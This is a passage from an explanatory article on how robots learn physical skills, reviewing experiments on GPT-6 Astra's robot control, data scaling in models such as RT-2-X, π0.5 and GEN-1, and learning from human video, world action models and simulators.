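| Pick up and place rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
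| Turn, approach and stop (humanoid) | 3 of 3 |
| Pick up an object and drop it (humanoid) | 2 of 3 |
| Fold cloth (one of the single arms) | 2 of 4 |
| Navigate and search (one of the wheeled robots) | 9 of 23 |
| Insert a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |

Real motors limit how often Astra can retry a failed grasp. During repeated grasps, the finger joints of one robot hand stalled and heated to 62 °C, the limit Astra had set for itself, interrupting the attempt. A wheeled robot's torso overheated and ended both attempts to collect flowers. In two of three plug-insertion trials on one arm, a collision fault in a joint stopped the robot, and Astra had no way to recover from it.

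The slow responses make these problems worse because motors have more time to overheat and people have to supervise for longer. On the humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run computing its next move, and a single pickup took more than an hour.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a two-armed robot on a wheeled base. Without demonstrations, Astra succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts, including all five attempts to put a block in a bowl. While rearranging fruit and vegetables, it knocked over a shelf. The software checked that the joints could reach each position, but it didn't check what the arm might hit on the way.

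### Would faster answers or a better interface help?

Faster inference would have saved the egg, and it would make long attempts on real robots cheaper and safer. It alone cannot fix the failures in RoboDojo, where the simulator paused for every decision. It could still help indirectly, because a faster and cheaper model could make smaller moves and look at the scene more often.

The interface also leaves out information that a robot could provide. The table shows Astra's success rates, in percent, when Zhou and colleagues gave it more information.

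| What they added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A depth map (four simulated household tasks) | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Force readings as text (five simulated contact tasks) | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| Demonstrations (simulated tasks with tight spaces or awkward grips) | 11.1 | 50.0 |
| One demonstration (five tasks on a real robot) | 40.0 | 80.0 |

The first two rows suggest that some failures in precision and contact come from missing measurements. The form of the information also matters, because images from the touch sensors raised success only to 30%, while the same kind of information presented as text raised it to 50%. But about half of the attempts with force readings still failed.

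A better camera view can also help. On a one-armed robot, Astra couldn't see the mouth of a vase while lowering a flower into it, and it dropped the flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, it pointed the free arm's camera at the vase and succeeded. This is only one pair of examples, but limited vision is a plausible cause of other failed insertions.

The last two rows are better evidence that Astra lacked information about how to move, because demonstrations helped without giving the robot new sensors or controls. When Zhou and colleagues told Astra to transfer objects from a cup to a drawer, it sometimes kept reaching for objects that the gripper couldn't grasp inside the cup. After a demonstration, it tipped the cup in all five attempts. Astra also failed in all five attempts to grasp a mango that was too long for the gripper to hold lengthwise. A demonstration helped it turn the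 gripper to grasp the mango across its shorter side, and it then succeeded in three of five attempts.

These results contrast with those on RoboDojo, where one demonstration lowered Astra's success. Zhou and colleagues designed several of their tasks around an unusual grip or strategy, which a demonstration can show. If Astra already uses the right strategy but misses by a few millimeters, a demonstration from another layout may not help.

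Other failures also look like gaps in physical understanding. In the simulated apartment, Astra kept pushing an unfamiliar tap that it needed to turn, and the sink overflowed. It opened a refrigerator with one arm but stood where the door blocked its other arm from reaching the food. When it let go of the handle to reach in, the door swung shut. Faster responses might have limited the flood, but they wouldn't have corrected how Astra used the tap or where it stood.

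Even these cases don't prove that the knowledge was missing. Astra might be able to explain in words how a tap works or why a door would get in the way, yet not use that knowledge when choosing a movement. Zhang and colleagues describe the RoboDojo failures as limits in physical common sense, meaning an implicit grasp of contact, force and collisions. But they acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish missing knowledge from limits in perception or the interface. For example, Astra could move the arms only by naming target positions, which may be unable to express a continuous push or twist.

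The test with the block already in the robot's hand rules out some of these explanations. The simulator waited for every decision, Astra could command all 22 joints of the hand, and it didn't have to find or pick up the object. Astra still barely moved the fingers. But it received only images and the state of the hand, without the written force readings that helped in other contact tasks. It also had to give commands as joint positions, which it does less well even with ordinary arms.

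## Which physical skills still need robot data, and how much?

GPT-6 Astra often reaches the right object but then fails to grasp it, line it up or turn it in the robot's fingers. Other models have learned some of these skills from physical data. They needed anywhere from a few seconds to many hours of data for a new task, depending largely on what they had learned before.

### Skills from another robot's recordings

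The most direct evidence that robots' movements come from physical data is an experiment with RT-2's successor, RT-2-X. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled recordings from 34 laboratories and trained RT-2-X on a subset covering nine kinds of robot arm. They then tested Google's robot on tasks involving objects and skills that were missing from that robot's own recordings but present in Bridge, a dataset recorded with a different arm, the WidowX. The table gives success rates in percent.

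| Robot data used in training | Tasks from Bridge | New objects and scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Google's robot only (RT-2) | 27.3 | 62 |
| Nine kinds of robot (RT-2-X) | 75.8 | 61 |
| The same, without Bridge | 42.8 | 54 |

RT-2, RT-2-X, and a version of RT-2-X trained without the Bridge data all have 55 billion parameters and started from web pretraining, so web knowledge cannot explain the differences between them. Adding other robots' data to RT-2's training, which produced RT-2-X, raised success on the Bridge tasks by 48.5 percentage points, and removing the Bridge data took away 33 of those points. RT-2-X was no better than RT-2 with new objects and scenes, which RT-2 already handled fairly well. The Bridge tasks combine unfamiliar objects with unfamiliar skills, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from new movements.

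Surprisingly, the recordings helped a different robot even though O'Neill and colleagues did not align the robots' coordinate systems. The same seven numbers could therefore specify a position for one arm and a speed for another.

RT-2-X also needed web pretraining. A 5-billion-parameter version trained from scratch on the same robot data scored 0% on the Bridge tasks, while one that started from a web-trained backbone scored 48.7%. As with RT-2, a network this large may simply be hard to train from scratch on robot data.

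### More homes or more demonstrations?

More varied data can help even when the amount stays the same. Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on mobile-robot recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, showing each version the same number of different samples. Performance on household tasks in unfamiliar rooms generally improved with the number of locations. The 104-location version did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test rooms.

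The mobile-robot recordings totaled only about 400 hours. They were not enough alone, because performance was much worse without earlier training on other robots and other kinds of data, even for a model that had trained in the test rooms.

The number of demonstrations matters more when a robot has to learn one particular task. Chand and Villa Floran measured this for six VLAs on LIBERO. On the Spatial suite, five of the six reached 97% to 99% success with all 432 demonstrations. With 50, about five per task, the same five models ranged from 31% to 94%. On the Long suite, π0.5 reached 63.5% success with 25 demonstrations, while π0 reached 49.8% with 100.

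A newer model does not always need fewer demonstrations. NVIDIA trained GR00T N1.6 and N1.7 on more data than N1.5 and reported better zero-shot performance, but N1.5 learned from fewer demonstrations on three of the four suites.

### Learning to put a ball in a basket

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) ran a similar test on a real robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The robot had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. One of the policies, ACT, has no vision-language backbone. Its image network was pretrained on ImageNet, but ACT learned everything else from the demonstrations, which averaged 17 seconds each.

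| Demonstrations | Total recording time | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 minutes | 3% | 40% |
| 25 | 7 minutes | 28% | 70% |
| 50 | 14 minutes | 45% | 68% |
| 100 | 28 minutes | 93% | 75% |
| 200 | 57 minutes | 88% | 73% |

π0.5's earlier training gave it a large advantage with 12 or 25 demonstrations, but no measurable advantage with 100 or more. ACT's lead at the bottom of the table could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 40 attempts.

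ACT learned to reach the ball before it learned to grasp it. With 12 demonstrations, it usually closed the gripper without the ball between the fingers. With 25 or 50, it usually got the gripper around the ball but often lost it. With 100, it got the gripper around the ball in 59 of 60 attempts and rarely dropped it. π0.5 reached the ball almost every time after 25 demonstrations, but more demonstrations hardly improved its grasp, and it carried the ball in only 28 to 31 of every 40 attempts.

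This plateau may come from the training method. Cowling froze π0.5's vision-language backbone and trained only the action expert. When Chand and Villa Floran did the same on LIBERO's Spatial suite, π0.5's success rate fell by 23 points to about 74%, close to the plateau on the real arm. Cowling also used the same number of training steps for every dataset size, which may have been too few for the larger ones.

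A policy can also copy unintended parts of a demonstration. In the recordings, the operator typically sat still for almost three seconds before starting. Diffusion Policy, another model without a vision-language backbone, failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle period from the recordings, the policy failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts.

### What half a million hours of data can do

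Generalist, a company co-founded by two researchers who worked on RT-2, has trained on far more physical data. Its first model learned from 270,000 hours of manipulation in homes, warehouses and other workplaces, according to the company's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. In November 2025, Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours a week.

Generalist pretrained models on different amounts of this data, fine-tuned each on 16 groups of tasks, and measured how far their predicted actions were from the recorded ones. The error L followed a power law:

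L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D is the number of recorded movements in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each group of tasks. The error keeps falling as data grows, but each improvement costs more than the last. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 21%, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as much.

A lower prediction error does not guarantee a higher success rate, as ScaleVLA's charger experiment showed. But Generalist also found that more pretraining data raised success rates on real robots when the models had only 5.6 hours of data from the target tasks. The best results, up to 99%, came from combining the full pretraining dataset with more than 550 hours of task data.

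Model size mattered too. A 1-billion-parameter model soon stopped improving, while models with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving. O'Neill and colleagues had found something similar when they trained the much smaller RT-1 on data from all nine kinds of robot. Its success rate on Google's original tasks fell from 92% to 73%, while the 55-billion-parameter RT-2-X scored 91%. A larger model may therefore help more when there is a lot of physical training data.

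GEN-1 followed in April 2026, pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of data that Generalist recorded with devices people wear while they work. Pretraining used no robot data, and GEN-1 then needed about an hour of it for each task. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
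| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |

The improvement from the first column to the second shows the value of physical pretraining. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret because GEN-1 also uses reinforcement learning, human guidance and a new way of running the model. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on every task the company has tried.

GEN-1's developer says it trained the model from scratch on its own physical data. If so, a robot can learn to move very reliably without starting from a model trained on the web.

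GEN-1.5, from August 2026, can attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without changing its weights. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports average success of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Five minutes of demonstrations and ten training steps raised this to 83%.

The model can also adapt a skill. After five minutes of demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana as a brush. When given a dustpan, it used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. As far as Generalist knows, neither the model's pretraining data nor its fine-tuning data contained a dustpan used this way.

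But this does not mean a robot can learn to open a jar from scratch in a few seconds, because most of the skill came from months of physical pretraining. Ten training steps changed GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%, and Generalist describes such brief adaptation as closer to reminding the model of something "it nearly knows".

Outside researchers cannot check how much pretraining this took. The Chinese news report *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (LiYuan, 2026) notes that Generalist has not disclosed GEN-1.5's exact size, how much of it the company trained from scratch, or its full training method. The announcement also does not state how many hours of data the model learned from or how many attempts the success rates are based on.

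### What a robot learns from practice

A policy that only imitates demonstrations tends to copy the operator's speed, and it has little experience recovering from its own mistakes. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) compares the robot to a person learning to assemble boxes, who still has to practice even with a teacher to show the method and correct mistakes.

The company's training method, RECAP, uses demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections people make during those attempts. It is a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate network, the value function, estimates how well an attempt is going. An action's advantage is how much better or worse the result was than the value function estimated.

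Suppose the value function estimates that a box will take another 40 seconds to fold. Two seconds later, it should estimate 38. If it estimates 30, the last movement was 8 seconds better than expected. If the robot has dropped the box and the estimate is now 55, the movement was 17 seconds worse. During training, the policy receives a label of "good" or "bad" with each action. When the robot is working, its software sets the label to "good", so the policy can learn from failed attempts without imitating them.

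Physical Intelligence reports that, on some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled throughput (tasks completed per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. Much of the throughput gain probably came from speed. If the failure rate fell from 20% to 10%, for example, success would rise only from 80% to 90%, so the robot would also have to work almost 1.8 times as fast to double its throughput. The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso, in some cases for hours.

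GEN-1 also became faster than the people who demonstrated its tasks. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for GEN-0 and π0 with identical boxes. Generalist attributes the speed to practice, the new way of running the model, and pretraining on fast human movements, but does not measure the effect of each. People work more slowly when they steer a robot remotely, partly because they cannot feel what it touches.

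Recordings of people's mistakes may provide some of the same benefit. According to LiYuan, NVIDIA's Jim Fan thinks GEN-1.5 may recover well because its training data includes people fumbling, adjusting and trying again.

### Is there a 100,000-year data gap?

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset of people steering robots was then about one year long. Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, disagrees with technology leaders who expect large datasets to make humanoid robots capable of factory work and housework within a few years. The Robot Report names Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang among those leaders.

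A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, each worth three quarters of a word, and a person reads 240 words a minute without stopping:

15 trillion × 0.75 / 240 ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 89,000 years.

Goldberg notes that companies had collected a year's worth of robot data in less than a year. At that rate, it would take about 100,000 years to collect as much robot data as the text used to train a language model.

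The rate has already changed. The table converts the sizes of several datasets into years of continuous recording.

| Dataset | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5's mobile-robot recordings | About 400 | 0.05 |
| CogACT2's public robot data | 9,844 | 1.1 |
| Ambi Robotics' package sorting | About 193,000 | 22 |
| GEN-0's physical data | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1's physical data | Over 500,000 | Over 57 |

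About 70% of CogACT2's hours come from simulators, according to figures from Liang and colleagues. Generalist's hours come mainly from people, so they may not count as robot data by Goldberg's definition, which requires video paired with a robot's motor commands. Even if they do, reaching 100,000 years of data at 10,000 hours a week would take almost 1,700 years.

However, robots may not need as much data as language models. Many robot models start with a web-trained backbone, which reduces what they have to learn from robot data. Hours of reading and hours of movement are also hard to compare. At 240 words a minute, an hour of reading contains 14,400 words, while an hour of π0.5's control data contains over three million numbers, though many of them are easy to predict from the ones before.

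Existing robots have also learned useful skills with far less than 100,000 years of data. π0.5 could tidy unfamiliar homes after training on 400 hours of mobile-robot data and a larger amount from other sources. GEN-1 folded boxes 200 times in a row after training on less than 100 years of recordings. Neither is a general-purpose robot, and nobody knows how much data one would need. If reliability improves according to something like Generalist's power law, removing the last few failures could take a very large amount of data.

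A large dataset also doesn't help much with new tasks if it covers only one kind of work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected its 22 years of data by sorting more than 100 million packages, at about seven seconds each. π0.5 learned from a tiny fraction as many hours of data, but they came from about 100 homes, which is probably better preparation for tidying an unfamiliar kitchen.

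Goldberg expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually. The disagreement is mainly about how long this will take and what companies should do in the meantime. He proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as motion planning, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work. They would then collect data as they worked, first for one skill and then for related ones. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) repeated the warning about scarce data after GEN-0's release. But GEN-0 suggests another way to collect data, by recording people already doing the work.

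### Does dexterity require touch?

More data may not help if it leaves out the relevant information. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous, despite the enormous sums investors are spending on their training. He argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, which videos of people's hands do not record.

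Policies without touch sensors have done better than a strong version of this argument would predict. In Cowling's experiment, ACT used two cameras and the robot's joint positions to put the ball in the basket in 37 of 40 attempts after 100 demonstrations. ScaleVLA's policy also plugged in its charger using only images and the robot's state.

Joint positions can provide a crude substitute for touch. If a gripper stops halfway through a command to close completely, something is probably between its fingers. The remaining gap shows roughly how wide the object is, but not whether it is slipping or where it touches each finger.

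GEN-1's 99% success rates are harder to use as evidence against Brooks. The people who recorded its training data could feel what they were handling, and GEN-1.5 receives data from "other" sensors that Generalist does not describe. If these include touch sensors, the results could support him.

Other results are closer to what Brooks would expect. Astra did much better at contact tasks when it received written force readings. Yu and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations of a simulated assembly task for two dexterous hands, but none succeeded in more than 1.3% of attempts when the scene varied fully. Missing touch information may have contributed, but so may the difficulty of controlling many finger joints.

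Touch therefore doesn't seem necessary for simple grasps or for some insertions, although it can help a great deal with tasks that depend on force. Brooks's argument is about human-like dexterity, so a two-fingered gripper picking up a ball does not refute it. A fairer test would be to train the same policy on the same demonstrations with and without touch readings, on tasks such as turning an object in the hand.

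### How much data each skill has needed

The table lists amounts of physical data that worked in particular experiments. Most researchers did not look for the minimum, and a different object or higher reliability could require much more.

| Skill | Physical data used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | None for the name itself, but varied robot data to connect it to a movement | Without data from stationary robots in homes, π0.5 went for the right unfamiliar object in 33% of attempts |
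| Reaching | 25 demonstrations (7 minutes) after broad pretraining | π0.5 reached the ball in at least 37 of 40 attempts |
| Grasping | 100 demonstrations (28 minutes) without robot pretraining | ACT picked up the ball and delivered it in 37 of 40 attempts |
| Insertion | 171 demonstrations of the whole task and 132 of the insertion alone | ScaleVLA plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts, or 8 of 15 with altered layouts |
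| Folding | About 1 hour of robot data after more than 500,000 hours of physical pretraining | GEN-1 folded boxes with 99% success |
| In-hand turning | No demonstrations, but trial and error for each task in simulation | The trained policy kept a simulated block close to its target angle 63.5% of the time |

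## Can video or simulation replace robot data?

People collected most of the physical data behind these skills by steering robots or by wearing recording devices while they worked. Ordinary video is far easier to get, and it shows details of movement that captions and photographs lack. A video of someone untying a shoelace, for example, shows which end to pull, in which direction, and how the loop comes apart, while a photograph shows only the knot. But the video doesn't show how hard the person pulled, and it doesn't include motor commands.

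### Treating a person as another robot

One way to recover the missing commands is to track people's hands. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence did this with π0.5. People wore a camera on the head and small cameras on the wrists. Software reconstructed the head camera's path and the positions of 17 points on each hand. It used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to calculate a position and rotation that stood in for a gripper's, and π0.5 learned to predict how these would change.

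π0.5 learned to open and close its gripper only from robot data, because it is hard to tell from video how open a hand is while it holds something.

The team recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks and combined these recordings in equal parts with robot recordings of the most similar tasks. Each test included something shown only in the human recordings. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts in the first two rows, the percentage of objects placed correctly in the third, and sorting accuracy, also in percent, in the last.

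| What only the people showed | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new kitchen | 32 | 71 |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25 | 50 |
| Clearing new kinds of objects from a table | 53 | 63 |
| Sorting eggs by color | 57 | 78 |

The robot already knew how to pick up and pack eggs, and it learned from the videos which carton each egg belonged in. None of the four tests clearly calls for a movement that the robot data lacked, so they provide little evidence about whether a robot can learn new motions from video. But the videos did help with movement as well as planning. In the two tidying tasks, the robot did best when both the part of the model that chose subtasks and the part that moved the arms had learned from the videos.

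Kareer and colleagues found that human video helped only after the model had trained on a lot of robot data. Adding the videos brought no benefit when they started from a vision-language model with no robot training, or from one trained on robot data with a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks. The gains became substantial at three quarters of the variety and were largest when the pretraining also included other kinds of robot. As the pretraining became more varied, the model's internal features for human and robot recordings went from separate to increasingly overlapping.

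In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a movement a VLA predicts better when trained on more human video. They kept the robot data fixed at about 350 hours, some of it simulated, and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours, drawn from 18,000 hours of raw video. The VLA's error in predicting a real robot's wrist position fell by 20%, but its errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not consistently improve.

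Hand tracking may be too imprecise. An error of a few millimeters hardly affects an arm's path, but it can change which part of a finger touches an object. Human and robot hands may also need different adjustments to keep hold of the same object. In simulated kitchen tasks, the VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, but with 240 attempts, the increase could be due to chance.

### Actions inferred from successive frames

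Most videos on the web have no reliable hand tracking. Researchers can still train a network to make up its own labels for what happened between two frames, known as latent actions. An inverse model I receives the current frame xₜ and the next one, xₜ₊₁, and outputs a short code z. A forward model F receives only the current frame and the code, and has to predict the next frame. Training minimizes

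‖F(xₜ, z) − xₜ₊₁‖², where z = I(xₜ, xₜ₊₁).

The code has to be small, or the inverse model could pass on the whole next frame.

Suppose each frame contains only the position of a cup, which can move 3 cm left, move 3 cm right or stay where it is. The code has three possible values. A cup at 10 cm may end up at 7, 10 or 13 cm, so the forward model needs the code to tell these outcomes apart. The simplest solution is for one value, say A, to mean "3 cm to the right" wherever the cup starts. The network then has a category for moving right, learned without any labels.

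A robot cannot execute "A", so researchers still need some robot recordings that include both frames and commands, from which a second network can learn which command produces A on that robot. The code also leaves out how the cup moved, so it could be the same for a gentle push and a hard one if the cup ended up in the same place.

The loss also doesn't force A to mean the same thing from every starting position. In *See Once, Then Act*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied codes that an earlier method had inferred from one scene to a different scene, and got different motions. They added a training objective that penalizes this inconsistency, and trained the codes on data from people and robots together so that both would share them.

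Predicting whole frames is also a poor way to learn finger movements, because they change few pixels. *Joint-Aligned Latent Action* (2026) therefore drops the forward model. It trains a VLA's internal features to match the inferred action and, where hand tracking exists, to predict the tracked movement. This allowed training on both 1,000 hours of laboratory video and clips of everyday activity without hand tracking. The method still required training an action network on robot demonstrations afterwards.

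### Learning a task from one video

*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive result with human video. A two-armed robot watches one video of a person doing an unfamiliar task, then attempts the task with no change to its weights. Preparing a new skill takes 29 seconds on average, about as long as recording the video.

People and robots work at different speeds, so HOST estimates how far through the task the robot is and finds the corresponding part of the video. Suppose a person starts pouring six seconds into the video, but the robot takes 20 seconds to pick up the bottle. If HOST matched the two by elapsed time, the robot would try to pour before it had grasped anything. Once HOST has found the corresponding part, it predicts what the robot's cameras should show during the next part of the task and works out commands that would produce those images.

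HOST succeeded 62% of the time on tasks whose skills were missing from its training data. The best policy given only a written instruction, with no video, succeeded 17% of the time. Another policy reached 56% after fine-tuning on 50 robot demonstrations per task, but then did much worse on tasks it had already learned.

Showing the model a video was not enough alone. When Chen and colleagues gave the model the whole video without matching it to the robot's progress, success fell to 21%. When they kept the matching but had the model produce commands from the video without estimating its progress or predicting images, success was 34%.

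HOST had already learned from 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks, and from 5,847 human videos paired with robot recordings of the same tasks. It performed poorly without the first stage of training, in which it learned to follow one robot recording while predicting another. Its ability to learn a new task from a single video therefore depends on earlier practice with many other tasks. Chen and colleagues tested HOST on only one kind of robot, and they note that video doesn't convey the contact forces that fine manipulation depends on.

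### Starting from a video generator

Unlike a vision-language model, a video generator learns to predict how a scene will change, so it may be a better starting point for learning to move. A world action model is a policy that predicts future images and actions together.

DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built at NVIDIA, starts from a 14-billion-parameter video generator trained on web video. Its prediction splits into two parts:

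p(v, a | o, ℓ, s) = p(v | o, ℓ, s) × p(a | o, v, s),

where o is the images so far, ℓ the instruction, s the state of the robot's joints, v the future images and a the commands. The first part is what a video generator already does, though it has to learn what this particular robot looks like. The second asks which commands would turn the present scene into the predicted one. The instruction appears only in the first part, so it affects the commands through the predicted images.

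In practice, one network produces both parts at once by flow matching, the method that π0 uses for actions. Each chunk covers 1.6 seconds and 48 commands. Real camera images then replace the predicted ones, which stops errors in the video from building up. A simple version took 5.7 seconds to compute each chunk, but Ye and colleagues reduced that to 0.15 seconds using two NVIDIA data-center processors.

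DreamZero learned from about 500 hours of people steering a two-armed robot in 22 homes, shops, offices and other places. Ye and colleagues tested it on ten tasks missing from those recordings, including ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. It made 39.5% progress on average, compared with 16.3% for the best VLA, which had trained on thousands of hours of other robot data and then on the same recordings. The VLAs often tried to grasp an object whatever the instruction was.

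VLAs that started from a vision-language model and were then trained on only the 500 hours made less than 1% progress. The robot data was the same, which supports video pretraining, but pretraining may not explain the whole gap. These VLAs also scored close to zero on easy pick-and-place tasks, which similar models have learned from far less data in other studies. They may have been badly suited to long, varied recordings with few repetitions.

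Progress scores are also higher than success rates. Using models trained on the public DROID recordings, Ye and colleagues tested a different, single-arm robot on 20 tasks whose verbs never appear in that data. DreamZero completed nine of its 40 attempts (22.5%), and the two VLAs completed five and three.

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) uses a smaller video generator, with 2 billion parameters, and much less robot data. The model treats a chunk of commands as another frame of video, so it needs no separate action network. It learned four tasks on a real two-armed robot from 15 to 80 demonstrations each. It averaged 93.6 points out of 100, more than π0.5, even though π0.5 had already been trained on a large amount of robot data.

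The researchers also trained the same network on the same demonstrations without the video pretraining. Its average score on LIBERO fell by only 3.9 percentage points, but its score for folding a real shirt fell from 99.5 to 80.8. The robot moved so jerkily that the team stopped the tests to protect it. This result covers only one task, but it isolates the effect of video pretraining better than a comparison between different models would. It suggests that the pretraining made the movement easier to learn.

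### World action models against VLAs

Comparisons on shared tests have produced contradictory results. Two involve Fast-WAM, a world action model with no robot training before it learned the benchmark tasks. *PINT* (Guo, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compares it with StarVLA, a VLA also without earlier robot training, and Liang and colleagues list its results beside those of π0.5. The table gives percentages.

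| Test | World action model | VLA |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks on a real robot (progress) | DreamZero, 39.5 | Best of those tested, 16.3 |
| RoboCasa kitchens | Cosmos Policy, 67.1 | GR00T N1.5, 64.1 |
| LIBERO-Plus | Fast-WAM, 51.5 | StarVLA, 75.0 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized scenes after training in tidy ones | Fast-WAM, 1.9 | π0.5, 47.9 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized scenes after training in both kinds | Fast-WAM, 91.8 | π0.5, 76.8 |

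Cosmos Policy's lead on RoboCasa is small, but it used 50 demonstrations per task, while GR00T N1.5 used 300. On RoboTwin 2.0, Fast-WAM easily beat π0.5 when trained with randomized scenes and almost always failed when trained without them. Video pretraining evidently did not prepare it for unfamiliar lighting and clutter.

π0.5's earlier robot training probably explains much of its advantage there. In Guo and colleagues' tests in randomized scenes, StarVLA succeeded only 3.2% of the time, almost as rarely as Fast-WAM. Their own model, PINT, joins a vision-language model to a video generator and reached 15.5%. On a real robot, PINT matched π0.5 under familiar conditions, at 68% against 67%, but fell behind it under unfamiliar ones, at 24% against 35%.

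Size may matter more for video generators than for vision-language models. DreamZero made 50% progress on easy tasks with its 14-billion-parameter backbone and 21% with a 5-billion-parameter one. Yuan and colleagues found that a 5-billion-parameter video backbone gained little from extra human video, while a 14-billion-parameter one improved steadily. When trained on the same human and robot data, their world action model with the larger backbone succeeded 45.4% of the time and their VLA 43.8%, which is no real difference.

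In mid-September 2026, the best world action model on RoboDojo's public board, OpenWAM-α, had 17.18 points including partial credit, behind the trained policy DM0.5 with 24.90. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) then reported 29.39 points for a new world action model, PatchWAM, and a success rate of 23.60%, against 19.34% for DM0.5. *GreenWAM* (2026) reported a success rate of 10.49%, above π0.5 but well below PatchWAM and DM0.5. Agents built on general-purpose models soon overtook all of these policies. *HexaShell*, from October 2026, reports 69.92% for an agent that controls the robot through code.

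### Practice in a physics simulator

Video shows a robot what others did, while a simulator lets the robot try things itself, at no risk and often much faster than in reality. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which needs a reward (a score for how well each attempt went) but no demonstrations.

The difficulty is that the simulator is never quite right. If a policy learns to walk on a floor with exactly one level of friction, it may slip on a real one. Researchers therefore vary the physics from one attempt to the next, which they call domain randomization. They look for parameters θ that maximize the average reward

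E[R(π_θ, ξ)],

where each attempt draws a new set of conditions ξ, such as friction, body mass, motor strength and the delay before a command takes effect. Suppose the friction of the real floor is 0.6 and training covers everything from 0.3 to 1.0. The policy never learns the value for the real floor, but it has to cope with 0.6 along with the rest. It can also adjust as it goes, because the legs respond differently on a slippery surface.

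Simulation works well for training robots to walk. The simulator mainly has to model the robot's own body, whose dimensions and masses the manufacturer knows. The feet touch the ground in a few places, and the ground is usually firm. A walking policy can rely on joint and balance sensors, so the simulated scene doesn't have to look realistic. The reward is easy to define as speed in the right direction without falling. The robot can also correct a slightly misplaced foot at the next step. Real data is then used mainly to check and tune the simulator.

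In manipulation, the object is different every time, and its exact shape, weight and surface are usually unknown. A plug that meets a socket at a slight angle may slide in or jam, depending on details of friction and shape that simulators only approximate. Cloth has no fixed shape, so a simulator has to track bending, stretching and contact at many points. Randomizing a simulator's parameters can cover uncertainty about their values, but it can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out. Too wide a range can also make a policy clumsy, since a grip firm enough for the heaviest object may crush the most delicate one. Someone also has to build a scene and a reward for every task.

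Robots can still learn some hand skills in simulation. A policy trained there by trial and error kept a block turning in a simulated hand far better than Astra did. Because the hand was simulated, this result doesn't show that the skill would transfer to a real one.

Simulation can also stretch a small number of demonstrations. The program MimicGen cuts a recording into segments, shifts each one to fit the object's new position, and rejoins them. RoboCasa supplies 50 human demonstrations per task and 1,000 that MimicGen generated. This saves a lot of labor, but the generated movements are variations on what a person did.

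### Practice in a learned simulator

A video model that learns to predict what the cameras will show after a given action can replace the hand-built simulator. This learned world model needs no equations for cloth or friction, but it can make errors that a physics engine does not. Cosmos Policy's model, trained only on demonstrations, could predict that the gripper still held the slider of a plastic bag after its grip had slipped, because good demonstrations rarely show a slip.

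The researchers corrected this by training the model further on 648 recorded robot attempts, including failures. The robot could then propose several movements, predict the result of each, and carry out the most promising one. This raised its score by 12.5 points on two difficult tasks, but the robot took about five seconds to choose two seconds of movement.

*WISE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions to train the policy rather than to choose each movement. When the robot is about to touch something, the policy proposes several action chunks. A world model predicts what would follow each one, and a separate network scores the predicted images for progress. Training then makes the better proposals more likely and the worse ones less likely. Across five simulated tasks, including threading and making coffee, this raised π0's average success from 49.7% to 59.5% and π0.5's from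 52.3% to 60.2%.

On three of the tasks, predicting outcomes throughout the attempt took over four times as much computing time as predicting only around contact, and the success rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. Errors accumulate as the model predicts further from its own predictions, so long imagined attempts can teach the policy the wrong movements. WISE also began with policies that had learned from large amounts of robot data and already succeeded about half the time. It refined movements they could sometimes make, rather than teaching a robot to move from scratch.

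### Does video get past RT-2's limit?
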